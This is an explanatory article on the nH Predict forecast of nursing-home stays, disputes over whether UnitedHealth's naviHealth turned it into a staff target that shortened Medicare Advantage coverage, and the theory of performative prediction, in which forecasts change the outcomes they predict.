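The order can change. If she heals quickly and stops needing skilled care on day 9, the forecast is eight days too long, and a plan that followed it would pay for days that don't meet Medicare's test for coverage. The insurer's preferred number isn't always the lowest, because a plan also pays if she falls at home and returns to hospital. It might save money by keeping a frail patient in the facility a few days longer than it must cover.

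The forecast can differ widely from what the coverage test allows. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days after that, or about 29 days in total, according to Ross and Herman. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service, and LeadingAge said that traditional Medicare would have covered all the days but the plan did not. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that it is hard to tell whether such denials break the rules without all the details. For example, a patient who can safely receive the medicine at home may not need a facility.

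Need is the hardest of the four to measure, even in hindsight. Huberty described nine patients whose plans ended coverage, saying they needed only custodial care. For seven of them, she gave both the stay their doctors advised and the day they left. All seven lost coverage before the shortest stay their doctors had advised. Three left within two days of the advised period, and the other four stayed at least two weeks longer than the minimum their doctors had set. One of those four had lost therapy time during his appeal, and another left only because he had a stroke. These figures only partly support Huberty's statement to the senators that nearly all her patients' needs ended when their doctors had predicted, or sooner.

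Doctors also make forecasts on admission, and they are sometimes wrong. But a doctor estimates what the particular patient needs, and can revise that estimate after seeing her try to climb stairs. These cases were contested denials that reached a lawyer, so they can't show how often plans stop paying too early.

### When the use changes and the model does not

The label problem is present from the day developers train a model, but *objective drift* can come later. Objective drift is a change in what people use a model's output for, with no change in what the model was trained to predict, so someone checking the software would find nothing different.

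A coordinator can use the same 17-day forecast in three ways. The first is to order a walker so that it arrives before the patient goes home. If she stays until day 24, the walker sits unused for a week. The second is to decide when to review her records. An early review takes some staff time but doesn't harm the patient, provided that the reviewer looks at her condition and authorizes more days if she qualifies. The third is to treat day 17 as the date by which she should leave. In that case, she can lose a week of coverage if the forecast is seven days too short.

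The average stay of similar patients is a good enough forecast for ordering a walker or scheduling a review. It is a sound end date for coverage only if it matches the day the individual patient stops meeting Medicare's test for coverage, and the model's developers do not appear to have trained it to predict that day.

UnitedHealth Group acknowledges using the forecast for planning and scheduling but says that physicians decide on denials without relying on it. Former employees, however, told Ross and Herman that the forecast became a target after the 2020 purchase, which would be objective drift if they are right. One said that following the algorithm in place of clinical judgment was "very different from before we were owned by Optum".

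However, the forecast may always have had some role in ending stays, and the change after 2020 may have been one of degree. naviHealth sold its services to insurers on the promise of shared savings, and STAT's description of the original product includes a "target discharge date" among the outputs. Scully said he didn't believe the algorithm restricted necessary care when he owned the company. A case from 2019 gives some support to the idea that the forecast already helped end stays.

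### A forecast of 16.6 days

In June 2019, Frances Walter was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder. She was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin, and was allergic to pain medicine. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17.

Medical notes from that month described severe pain and showed that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She appealed while spending down her savings and enrolling in Medicaid. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

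Her insurer was Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. UnitedHealthcare had not started using naviHealth for this work, and Optum had not yet bought the company. So the case is evidence of how people at naviHealth could use the forecast before the purchase, but not of how UnitedHealth behaved.

The close match between the forecast of 16.6 days and the end of coverage on day 17 doesn't by itself show that the forecast influenced the physician's medical judgment. Across many thousands of stays, some denials will fall on the forecast day by chance, and those are the cases that reporters and lawyers notice. Day 17 also wasn't a rare day for a denial, since two of the nine patients in Huberty's testimony lost coverage then. The forecast could also have produced the match by affecting only the timing of the review. If a coordinator used it to schedule a review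 for about day 15, and the physician then honestly but wrongly concluded that Walter had recovered enough, the required two days' notice would have ended coverage on day 17.

The records that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth repeatedly referred to the forecast when assessing whether Walter met the coverage requirements. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is good evidence, more telling than the date, that the forecast had entered at least one coverage assessment, even though it isn't part of Medicare's test. naviHealth told STAT that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage determinations, and the director might have reached the same conclusion without the number.

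The judge ruled on whether Walter's own stay met Medicare's test for coverage, so the ruling does not show that the forecast was inaccurate. Patients like her may have stayed 16.6 days on average, even though three more weeks of covered care would have taken her to about day 38.

A second Wisconsin case looks similar. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The forecast was 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare sent notice that it was ending coverage a couple of days after that point. A judge later ordered payment in full. Two cases are more suggestive than one, but both came to light because patients fought their denials and won. We can't tell from either case what the reviewers would have decided if the same patient had arrived with a forecast of 40 days.

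## The theory of predictions that change their outcomes

Scholars have worried for about a century that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and since 2020 machine learning researchers have built a mathematical theory of the problem. If a forecast of 40 days would have kept Frances Walter covered for longer, then her actual forecast of 16.6 days helped to end her coverage when it did, but nobody has shown that a longer forecast would have had this effect.

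### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy accurately with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he thought that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the economy it described. For instance, if the government forecasts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant enough to prevent one, whereas forecasting an eclipse has no effect on when it happens.

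Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton popularized the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Merton wrote that the prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" (quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, 2024). For example, a rumor that a sound bank is failing can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

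In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued against the pessimists that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction to the forecast. If *ŷ* is the published forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) is the outcome that follows its publication, the forecast comes true when *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*.

Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home when victory looks safe, so that her share of the vote is 66 percent minus a fifth of the share a pollster publicly predicts. If the prediction is 60 percent, she gets 54 percent. If it is 55 percent, she gets 55 percent, and the prediction is right even though it changed the result.

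A forecast that stays accurate after people react to it always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be below 0 percent when the forecast is 0, or above 100 when the forecast is 100. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, an outcome that moves without jumps must equal it somewhere. If the outcome jumps, there may be no such point. For example, if a candidate gets 60 percent of the vote whenever her forecast is 50 or lower, and 40 percent whenever it is higher, every possible forecast is wrong. Organizations often act on forecasts through cutoffs, which can create such jumps.

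### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers mostly ignored this debate. Their standard theory assumes that the source of the data stays the same whatever model people use. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption. They call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Their opening example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes those borrowers more likely to default.

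The bank example can illustrate the theory with invented numbers and the arithmetic of a coin-flipping example in the paper. The bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. When it charges everyone the same interest rate, 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B default. The bank then bases each group's interest rate on the default rate it forecasts for that group. As a result, a group's default rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50 percent, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points its forecast is below 50 percent. The bank's model has a single setting, θ. It forecasts 50 percent plus θ for group A and 50 percent minus θ for group B.

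| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's settings | How far the two forecasts are from 50 percent |
| *D*(θ) | The distribution of data that results from using model θ | Who defaults once the bank sets interest rates with θ |
| ℓ | The loss, or error on a single case | The squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0 |
| Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) | The average loss of model θ on data that result from using model φ | How well θ fits the records the bank collected while using φ |
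| PR(θ) | Performative risk, which is Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) | The error the bank will see after it adopts θ |

In ordinary machine learning, *D* is the same for every θ, so a developer can compare models on one set of records. When predictions change outcomes, the developer has to evaluate each model on the data that its own use produces.

From its old records, the bank sets θ at 20 points and forecasts that 70 percent of group A will default. The higher interest rate raises the actual share to 74 percent. The bank retrains on the new records, which moves θ to 24, and 74.8 percent default. Another round of retraining moves θ to 24.8. The forecasts approach 75 percent, the point at which the forecast matches the share of group A that defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. At each step, the new model is the θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)), where θ is the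 model in use.

At 75 percent the model has reached *performative stability*, meaning that it fits the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on that data would return the same model. Formally, Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)) for every alternative θ′.

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest error on the data that results from its own use, so that Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ′)) for every θ′. The two definitions differ only in the data used to evaluate the alternative θ′, but different models can satisfy them.

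| Model | Forecast for group A | Defaults in group A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimum has the lowest error even though its forecast for group A is almost 7 points too high. The exaggeration raises group A's default rate and lowers group B's, which reduces the bank's error because borrowers are easier to predict when nearly all of one group default and nearly all of the other repay.

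Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a difference between learning and steering. If φ is the model in use now, the error of a new model θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on today's data, which a developer reduces by learning. The bracketed term is the change in error when the new model alters the data, which a developer reduces by steering people toward more predictable outcomes. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimum would have an error of 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.188. The bank would have to switch to the optimum to discover that its error then falls to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because none of the data it produces give anyone a reason to doubt it.

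### When retraining settles down

Retraining settled quickly in the bank example because borrowers responded only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The data that two models produce may differ by at most ε times the distance between the models' settings. The difference in data is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil.

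The other two quantities describe the loss. *Strong convexity*, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones. If we picture the error as a bowl, a high γ means steep sides and a well-defined bottom. *Smoothness*, β, sets a maximum for how much the bowl's slope can change when the data or the settings change.

Suppose a retraining moves the settings by a distance *d*. The data then shift by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the bowl by at most βε*d*. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, that moves the bottom by at most βε*d*/γ. So each retraining moves the model by no more than εβ/γ times the previous move. If this ratio is 0.4, a move of 10 units leads to one of at most 4, then 1.6, then 0.64, and the model settles. The model settles when people's reaction to a new model is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best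 model.

If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may still settle, but in some cases it never does. In one of the paper's examples, everyone gets the same forecast between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 1 when the forecast is below one half and always 0 otherwise. Retraining then switches the forecast between 1 and 0 forever.

Stable models are also close to optimal when the response is weak. The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. A developer who keeps retraining will therefore end up with nearly the lowest achievable error if the response is weak, but the theorem guarantees little if it is strong.

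### Predictions that act on one person

A forecast about a patient in nursing care may change when she leaves, but not her age or diagnosis. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study cases like this, in which a prediction affects a person's outcome but not their recorded characteristics. They write the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as *p*(*x*, *ŷ*), where *x* describes the person and *ŷ* is the prediction. In ordinary prediction, this probability doesn't depend on *ŷ*.

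Kim and Perdomo give the example of a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives those students extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. A developer who measured success by squared error would count each of these graduates as a mistake, while one who only wanted to minimize the share of students who don't graduate would ignore accuracy. Kim and Perdomo proved that a single predictor can supply good decision rules for many such objectives, including conflicting ones. Their method for building it uses data from randomly assigned decisions.

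A forecast can change a patient's outcome without harming her. If a discharge planner orders a walker for day 17 because of a 17-day forecast, the patient may be able to go home on day 17 instead of waiting for equipment. The forecast would then have shortened her stay without anyone cutting off care she needed.

How much a company can change outcomes also depends on people's alternatives. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures a firm's ability to steer a population by how far, on average, each action the firm could take would move people's data from what they would otherwise have been. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. If a video platform could choose between one algorithm that changes people's daily viewing by 4 minutes on average and another that changes it by 10, its performative power over viewing time would be 10 minutes.

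Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power can hardly do better than fitting a model to the data it has, while a firm with a lot of it can gain by steering people's behavior. In their model of a market, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person, and it falls when people can turn to competing firms or other options.

Patients have few good options once an insurer stops paying for a nursing stay, so the insurer appears to have considerable power over the length of stays. The effect of nH Predict's forecasts depends on how reviewers use them. Changing the forecasts could have a large effect on when coverage ends if reviewers treat them as targets, but would have little effect if reviewers ignore them when deciding on coverage, as UnitedHealth Group says they do.

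### Accurate forecasts are always possible and sometimes bad

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to Morgenstern's question and proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that hold up after people react to them. The proof applies when predictions affect outcomes but not people's characteristics. The outcome must lie within a fixed range, and the forecaster must be allowed to choose predictions partly at random. The response to a prediction can jump at a cutoff, which the condition for retraining does not allow.

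Predictions "hold up" here if they are calibrated. For example, the predicted event should happen in about 70 percent of the cases given a 70 percent chance. Perdomo's result also covers a stricter version, in which the predictions must be right on average within each of many groups.

The proof uses methods that statisticians had already developed for a harder problem, a repeated game in which a forecaster announces a prediction and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome. These methods keep the forecaster calibrated over many rounds, whatever the opponent does. Roughly, they track where past predictions were too high or too low and choose the next one so that the errors cancel. People who react to a forecast can't be harder to predict than an opponent who is trying to prove it wrong, so Perdomo runs such a method on a sample of people, saves the prediction rule from every round,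 and picks one of the saved rules at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample 100 times as large cuts it to about a tenth.

Perdomo then shows how bad a calibrated forecast can be. In one example, an event's probability is one point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point lower when the forecast is above 50, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly above 50 will be right on average, because the event happens 51 percent of the time in the first case and about 49 percent in the second. But the event then happens about half the time, and the squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster always said 0 percent, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time, and the error would be 0.01.

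The method compares each forecast only with the outcome that followed it. It works for every kind of reaction because it doesn't require information about how people would have reacted to other forecasts. Without that information, however, it can't show that a very different forecast would have made the world easier to predict. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictors calibrated in this way are performatively stable, so they share the echo chamber problem.

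Even a forecast with the lowest error may lead to an outcome nobody wants. In the same example, a forecaster who always says 100 percent also has an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99 percent of the time. If the event is a heart attack, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but 99 people in 100 have a heart attack under this forecast and 1 in 100 under the other.

### Models that harm patients and still look accurate

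van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen in medicine. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and then treats only those expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

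The usual check on such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The results below use invented survival figures for 100 patients of each type.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | AUC |
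|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

If twenty more patients die and they are the ones a model predicted would die, the model's score improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, giving it only to patients with a good prognosis will keep the model's AUC the same or raise it. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment's effect was not extreme.

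A hospital can also make the opposite error and drop a program that works because its model looks inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted and follows up with those at high risk. If the follow-up prevents readmissions, the predictions look less accurate.

In the cancer example, checking calibration is a better way to detect the problem. The model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a calibrated model stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if using it did not change outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

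A hospital can't tell from a change in calibration alone whether the model helped or hurt patients. Retraining the model on the new records would also erase the change. The model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and 20 percent would survive. It would then be calibrated and stable, even though these patients would still go untreated.

The records can mislead even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Some patients who die after doctors withdraw treatment would have died anyway and others would have lived, but the records of their deaths may look the same. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes stem-cell transplant patients from a form of life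 support because few of them are expected to survive. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital might never find out.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Like the correction for nursing stays that ended early, this works only if the records show which outcomes were influenced.

The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and one treatment that either everyone or no one received before the model was used. The proofs use no patient data. They show that a harmful model can pass a standard test, but not how often this happens.

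### Goodhart's law

A forecast that becomes a target brings to mind Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. Once families learn this, they can buy books, and the number of books no longer predicts success well.

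Performative prediction arguably differs from Goodhart's law because it doesn't require anyone to manipulate anything. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road after a concert, the road becomes slow even though every driver only wanted to get home.

When staff treat a forecast as a target and succeed in meeting it, the forecast becomes more accurate, although Goodhart's law is easily misread as predicting the opposite. The length of a stay becomes less closely connected to the patient's recovery, but comparing only forecasts with stays would not reveal this. Goodhart's law is a useful warning that something will go wrong, but it doesn't specify which comparison will reveal the problem. The formal theory separates the model, the data it produces and the objective, which makes it possible to say when accuracy is good evidence and when it isn't.

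### What the theory leaves out

According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most research so far has focused on finding stable models because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every other model, and an insurer or a hospital can't try them all on patients.

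The basic theory also assumes that people respond to a model the same way regardless of how often it is used or what came before it. But a nursing facility might get used to early discharge dates and start planning for them. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) lists newer work that allows for responses that depend on the past, neural networks, several interacting organizations, and mistaken assumptions about how people respond.

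Objective drift does not fit the basic theory well either. In the theory, the data change because the model changes, and *D* stays fixed. When managers turn a forecast into a target, θ stays the same and *D* changes, since the same 17-day forecast now leads to different decisions. The formulas still apply before and after such a change, but each period needs its own *D*. The results on retraining also assume that the developer retrains on fresh data collected under the latest model. Even if naviHealth has retrained nH Predict, its database may mix stays from before and after any change in how staff used the forecasts.

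Some critics think searching for stability is the wrong response. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, and that institutions should keep managing the effects instead of looking for an equilibrium. This criticism seems right about anyone who treats a stable model as a finished job, but it is a less persuasive reason to abandon the theory, since the theory's own results show that a stable model can be a bad one.

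In a dispute about whether a tool changed care, the original framework's most serious gap may be its lack of a baseline. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) points out that the framework only compares one model with another. It doesn't include the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. Records from a period when the model was in use may not settle the dispute either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when a model always gives the same forecast for the same patient description, it is hard to separate the forecast's effect from that of the patient's condition.

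## How the forecast became a staff target, 2019 to 2023

nH Predict's forecasts could change the length of a nursing stay only if naviHealth's care coordinators, or the physicians who review the cases they refer, acted on them. Most public knowledge of how these staff used the tool comes from stories that Ross and Herman published in STAT in 2023, which draw on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth Group rejects their conclusion that the tool drove denials, although naviHealth has confirmed some of the facts.

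### From the purchase to the target

Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm was useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. They objected to how managers used it after Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020. One former coordinator said the forecast went from a way to anticipate a stay to "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

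After the purchase, the clinical staff grew and Optum standardized their training. A training document updated soon afterwards gave coordinators a response to use when a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave. The response cited a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients around the country and included the question "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the aim was to get evidence from the nursing home that would justify a longer stay. The question is fair if the coordinator will accept a good answer, but a patient doesn't have to be unusual to stay longer than the forecast, since four of the ten similar patients in the earlier example did.

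In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages about physicians ending coverage for patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, a skilled service, when the algorithm indicated they could go home. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company wasn't aware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

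Staff wrote these messages at the time, so the messages are better evidence of the disagreement than later memories would be. They don't show that the forecast caused the denials, because a physician who hadn't read the notes could have made the same mistake without a forecast.

In 2022, naviHealth expected coordinators to keep stays within 3 percent of the forecast days, the first numerical target that STAT reported. The company lowered the figure to less than 1 percent in 2023. Patrick Conway, formerly Medicare's top clinician, ran the Optum division that included naviHealth. He favored lean management, an approach from Toyota's factories that focuses on removing waste, and argued that most people would rather be at home than in a nursing facility. In 2022, he and colleagues at Optum reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20 percent per episode of care.

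### A target for the total, not for each patient

One coordinator's written goals for 2023 called for a variance of "<1% overall" from the forecasts. Ross and Herman explain that naviHealth calculated the variance on patients' total days. If the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days in all. One patient could stay nine days longer than forecast if the others left a total of eight days early.

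Retellings have blurred whether the target applied to each stay or overall. A reader of Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) could easily think it limited every stay. *Denied by AI*, the Online News Association's page about an award for the STAT series, uses the more accurate phrase "overall target".

A target for the total is easier to defend than a limit on each patient. If the forecasts are right on average, a coordinator whose patients repeatedly stay longer than forecast may be approving unnecessary days or may have sicker patients, and a manager has good reason to find out which. But a 1 percent target allows very few extra days. One coordinator in STAT's reporting had 27 patients. If each were forecast to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days. A 3 percent target would allow about 14 extra days, and a 1 percent target would allow fewer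 than 5. One patient who needed another week would exceed the 1 percent target unless others left early.

The 2023 goals also counted "short stays", in which a patient quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. Counting them makes the target easier to meet, because a patient with a 17-day forecast who goes back to hospital on day 3 offsets 14 days that other patients stay beyond their forecasts. A return to hospital, though a bad outcome, would therefore have helped a coordinator meet the target. The 2022 goals didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, the change from 3 percent to 1 percent may have tightened the target less than it appears to, or not at all.

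It is less clear whose total naviHealth measured against the 1 percent target. The company told STAT that it based the target on company-wide data, but the goals document set it for one employee, and a presentation to a larger group of staff showed coordinators' monthly results against it. The coordinators met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so the forecast was not an absolute cutoff.

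### The evidence for penalties

The documents support the existence of the targets better than they support the penalties for missing them.

| Claim | Documents described by STAT | Former employees | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of less than 3 percent in 2022 | A coordinator's goals for that year | Amber Lynch said managers held her to it | No separate response reported |
| Target of less than 1 percent in 2023 | A coordinator's goals and a staff presentation | Lynch said managers held her to it | Confirmed as one of several performance measures |
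| Target applied to total days | The 2023 goals | Not the main subject of their accounts | Does not apply to an individual patient's care |
| Discipline or dismissal for missing it | None described | Lynch and other former coordinators | Does not judge performance on this measure in isolation |

Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former coordinator who gave STAT her name. She said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Her account is good evidence that the target counted in her evaluation, but we can't tell whether she would have kept her job if her paperwork had been on time.

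In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the tool's recommendations. No court has found that it does. A report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also mentions performance goals tied to the algorithm, but it cites STAT, so it is not an independent source.

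Coordinators' evaluation, pay and discipline records may contain better evidence. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to give the plaintiffs these records going back to November 2017, but the public will not see them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

### UnitedHealth's account

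UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning tool that gives coordinators time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find the patient somewhere else to live. Under the procedure described earlier, coordinators may approve more days but not deny them, and only physicians can end coverage. The company's lawyers say physicians make that decision "without relying on nH Predict".

naviHealth said much the same before the lawsuit. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, its spokesperson called the predicted lengths of stay "estimates only". UnitedHealth told STAT that it was false to say that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so.

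Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, supported the company's account in a sworn declaration in February 2026. She also said that staff use nH Predict to help set the dates of continued-stay reviews, but that the coordinator makes the final choice using clinical judgment. Her declaration is a little narrower than the lawyers' brief, because she swore that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, but not that physicians never take the forecast into account. Andrea Vogler, who oversees the physicians' training, described their reviews in a separate declaration without mentioning nH Predict.

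The company and its former employees also seem to disagree about whether coordinators could approve more days themselves. Former coordinators described asking for extensions and having most of those requests denied, which is odd if coordinators can approve the days themselves. Perhaps practice differed from policy, or the procedure changed between 2023 and 2026. The difference matters because a coordinator who can approve days alone has much more influence over how long patients stay.

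UnitedHealth Group resisted disclosing how it measures coordinators' performance. It argued that coordinators don't make denials, so these measures could not show that physicians relied on nH Predict. This is a reasonable argument about whether the tool replaced physicians, the central question in the lawsuit. But the forecast could still have shortened stays, because coordinators help determine which cases physicians see and when.

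### Four ways a forecast could shorten a stay

A forecast could shorten stays in at least four ways without formally deciding coverage. For each one, the company has admitted some use of the forecast, and former employees or internal documents suggest a stronger use. Nobody has measured the effect on stays.

| Route | Admitted by the company | Reported by others | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing the review | The forecast helps set review dates | naviHealth told coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date | Some stays ended sooner because of when the review took place |
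| Anchoring the reviewer | Until May 2023, staff ran a forecast report when referring an admission request to a physician | Physicians deferred to the forecast | Some physicians would have decided differently without it |
| Shaping discharge plans | Coordinators use the forecast to prepare for discharge | Training told coordinators to discuss a tentative date on their first visit | Some patients left sooner because people had planned for that date |
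| Measuring staff | The 1 percent target was one of several performance measures | Coordinators risked discipline for missing it | Coordinators approved fewer days than they otherwise would have |

A plan that reviews a case on day 15 and gives two days' notice can end coverage on day 17. An early review can identify a patient who no longer needs the facility, but reviewers make mistakes, and a patient first reviewed on day 15 can wrongly lose coverage a week earlier than one first reviewed on day 22.

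More reviews also create more chances for a mistake. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records immediately whenever a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. She said a win might gain the patient only three or four days. naviHealth replied that it may issue another denial if an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, no longer exists, or if it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

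The forecast may have influenced physician reviewers through anchoring, the tendency to let a number one has already seen pull one's judgment toward it. A physician who knows that similar patients left after 17 days may find it easier to believe that this one has recovered by then. In the 16.6-day case, a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast, which is the best evidence that it entered a physician's reasoning. The company's acknowledgment about forecast reports is weaker evidence because it concerns requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay.

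The Senate subcommittee found a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth. According to its notes, a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions. It is not clear who wrote the notes or for whom.

UnitedHealth Group emphasizes the forecast's use in shaping discharge plans. This can shorten a stay harmlessly, for example when a walker arrives in time for discharge. But a planned date can also seem settled before anyone knows how the patient will recover. The training document told coordinators to bring up the date again 24 to 48 hours before a denial, and managers audited the coordinators' records of these conversations.

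Lynch described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who couldn't manage the stairs in his home when his forecast date arrived. Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay, she said, so a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The nursing home's rehabilitation director said he couldn't climb stairs safely and wouldn't be going up and down them that way. If a patient in this position goes home without a denial, there is nothing to appeal, and the case won't appear in any count of denials.

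A performance target can lead to denials even if no physician sees the forecast. Suppose a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still qualifies on day 15 of a 17-day forecast. Approving another week would add to the coordinator's total, while referring the case to a physician might not. A coordinator worried about the target therefore has a reason to refer doubtful cases, and each referral could end in a denial.

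Appeals also add days to a stay. Lynch said naviHealth tracked the number of appeals for each coordinator and that her supervisor told her she had too many. The company said it asks patients why they appealed so that it can improve its services.

### Jim's case

These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside, as in the case of Jim, an 81-year-old man from Wisconsin. Huberty (2023), in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, told a Senate subcommittee that Jim went into hospital in May 2023 with pneumonia after COVID-19. He also had chronic lung disease and was having chemotherapy for lymphoma, but had managed all his daily activities himself before the infection. His doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of daily skilled therapy in a nursing facility. nH Predict forecast a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days.

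Jim received a denial on day 16, and his coverage ended two days later. He went home on day 25 because he feared the mounting cost. Staying for the full 30 days would have cost him more than $3,600. His family appealed twice and eventually won.

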